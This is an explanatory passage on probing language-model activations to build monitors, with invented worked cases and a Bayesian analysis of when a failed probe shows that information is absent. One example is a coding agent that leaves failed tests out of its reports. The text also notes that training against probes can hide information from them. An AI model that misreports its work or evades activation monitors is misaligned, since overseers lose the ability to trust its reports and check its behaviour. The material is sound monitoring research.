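To estimate ρ, a researcher can ask two people to label the same cases. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on a fraction 2ρ(1 − ρ) of the cases. This is the same as the nearest-neighbour formula because both methods compare two noisy labels for the same thing.

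### Stronger readers and interventions

Testing whether a person or a strong language model can predict the label from the text alone helps to find where the information is lost. If they can, the information reached the network, but it may not have survived to the layer and token that the probe reads. If people and strong language models fail even with everything the network received, the label may depend on something outside the input.

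The network's upper layers can serve as a much stronger probe. The researcher freezes everything up to the probed layer and trains the layers above it to predict the label, starting from their existing weights. These layers are already trained to process the activations, and they use information from every token. If the researcher retrains the lower layers too, the activations change, and a success shows only that the text contains the information.

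Unlike probes, interventions test whether the network uses the information. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) explain that removing a neuron and watching the behaviour can establish a causal link where other methods find only a correlation. If copying an activation from a harmful run into a harmless one reliably produces the harmful behaviour, the later layers have used something in it, so the information must be present. If the intervention has no effect, the information may still be present, because the network may ignore it or keep a second copy elsewhere. Räuker and colleagues also note that the effect of changing one neuron can depend on which others change with it.

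### An invented case that ends with a working monitor

In this invented example, a company wants to predict whether its coding agent will leave a failed test out of its final report. Half of the labelled runs contain such an omission. A linear probe reads 4,096 activations from a middle layer at the last token before the report. The company trains the probe on 400 runs and tests it on another 100, where its AUC is 0.55.

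With 50 test runs of each kind, the AUC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of 0.058. The true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.66. The company then labels 2,000 new test runs, half of each kind, and measures an AUC of 0.56. With this larger sample, that is 4.6 standard deviations above chance, so the probe does detect something, but far too weakly to be useful.

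The AUC rises to 0.61 with 1,600 training runs and 0.69 with 6,400. These scores fit the formula for estimation noise with s = 1.18, which predicts an AUC of 0.80 with unlimited data. A small network trained on the 6,400 runs scores 0.70, so there is no sign of a form gap.

The company then trains an attention probe on all tokens at the same layer. The probe scores 0.88, mostly by attending to the tokens that contain the test results.

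To check whether estimation noise explains the first probe's low score, the company plants a signal with s = 1.2 at the original token. The best possible AUC for this signal is 0.80, but the linear probe trained on 6,400 runs gets 0.69. The probe for the real label also scored 0.69, which is consistent with that explanation.

Two annotators relabel 200 runs and disagree on 19. If their mistakes are independent, each is wrong 5% of the time, and a perfect monitor would have a measured AUC of 0.95. The attention probe's measured AUC of 0.88 corresponds to 0.92 on the true labels.

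A language model that reads the transcripts scores 0.86, and the network's retrained upper layers score 0.93. In new runs with a failed test, removing the attention probe's direction from the activations lowers the omission rate from 30% to 12%. Removing a random direction lowers it only to 29%.

So the probe was weak because it had too few examples and read a token from which the information was much harder to extract. The company still doesn't know the Bayes error at that token, because the estimate of 0.80 applies to linear probes and the small network had too little data to reveal a modest nonlinear signal.

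### The same first score and the opposite verdict

In a second invented case, an online shop wants to know whether its refund agent's activations reveal that a customer's account has a fraud flag. The shop fits the same kind of probe at the last token of the request, using 400 requests for training and 100 for testing. The AUC is again 0.55.

The probe's score drops to 0.51 on 2,000 balanced test requests, less than one standard deviation above chance. It is 0.50 with 1,600 training requests and 0.51 with 6,400, and a small network scores 0.49. The shop then tries probes on 32 layers with three kinds of pooling. The highest of the 96 scores is 0.53, about the maximum expected from 96 independent chance scores. That probe scores 0.50 on another test set.

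With 6,400 training requests, the linear probe detects a planted signal with s = 0.43 in 80 of 100 trials. The best possible AUC for that signal is 0.62, so the probe would probably have detected a much stronger real linear signal. The small network is less sensitive and reliably detects a planted exclusive-or pattern only when the best possible AUC is at least 0.85.

In an audit, 2% of the fraud flags are wrong, too few to matter. A language model scores 0.50 on the text of the requests, and the shop's fraud investigators score 0.52 on a sample of 200. The network's upper layers, retrained on 20,000 requests, score 0.51. The same layers are right 98% of the time when trained to identify the product type, so the training method works.

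At this point, the information is probably missing, but there could still be a subtle nonlinear signal. An engineer then explains that the website reduces each request to a standard form with a product type, a price range and a reason from a menu. The shop's records show that customers with and without a fraud flag fill in this form in the same way. The agent receives the account record one step later, and a linear probe trained on 400 examples scores 0.97 at the first token after that record.

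This explanation is stronger evidence that the information is missing than any of the failed probes. No monitor can beat chance when its input has the same distribution in both groups, as in Fayyazi and colleagues' matched tasks.

### Is failure evidence of absence?

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a philosophical paper, argues for caution with the analogy of a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, so can an adult, but an adult may still succeed if the child can't. A small probe is like the child, and the network is like the adult. A probe's success is therefore good evidence that the information is there and that the network could use it, while a single failure is poor evidence that the information is absent.

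Yetman also gives the reply that researchers can try many different probes, and that if all of them fail, this is strong evidence that the information is absent, though further findings could overturn it.

Bayes' rule can show how strong. A reader here means any probe or other method that tries to extract the label, and its power is the probability that it succeeds if the information is present. A success multiplies the odds that the information is present by power/FPR, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − power)/(1 − FPR). Starting from a 50% probability and with a false-positive rate of 5%, the results are:

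| Power of the reader | Probability of presence after a success | Probability of presence after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80% | 46% |
| 80% | 94% | 17% |
| 95% | 95% | 5% |

When a probe is weak, its failure to find information is much weaker evidence that the information is missing than a success would be that it is present. This difference disappears for strong probes. At 95% power, the two results are equally strong evidence.

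Suppose five readers each have 80% power, with thresholds strict enough that the chance of any false positive among them is 5%. If their failures are independent, the probability that all five miss information that is present is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. Five failures then lower the probability that the information is present from 50% to 0.03%.

That is far too confident, because the readers can all fail for the same reason. Let h be the probability that the information, if present, takes a form that none of the five can read. All five then fail with probability h + (1 − h) × 0.00032. With h = 10%, the probability that the information is present falls only to 9.5%, and failures by a hundred more readers of the same kind would leave it there. If a new kind of reader that could detect half of the hidden forms also failed, the probability would fall to about 5%.

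The disagreement between Yetman's two points is therefore mostly about h. A planted signal measures a reader's power only for signals of that kind, and the result of Antos and colleagues means that no amount of data can determine h without further assumptions. To estimate h, researchers could run the same readers on many labels known to be present and count how often all of them fail. But this estimate would probably be too low, since people mostly know about information that someone has managed to read. It would also be too low if a developer had trained the network against similar probes, because that training could have pushed the information into a form they can't read.

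If a network's replies reliably differ depending on whether a property is present, its activations must contain information about that property. The probability that the information is somewhere in the network is then close to 100% before anyone trains a probe, so even a long run of failures is mainly evidence that the probes were too weak or read the wrong activations. Yetman suggests that when every probe fails, the network is probably relying on something like a look-up table, but even then its activations would have to contain the information.
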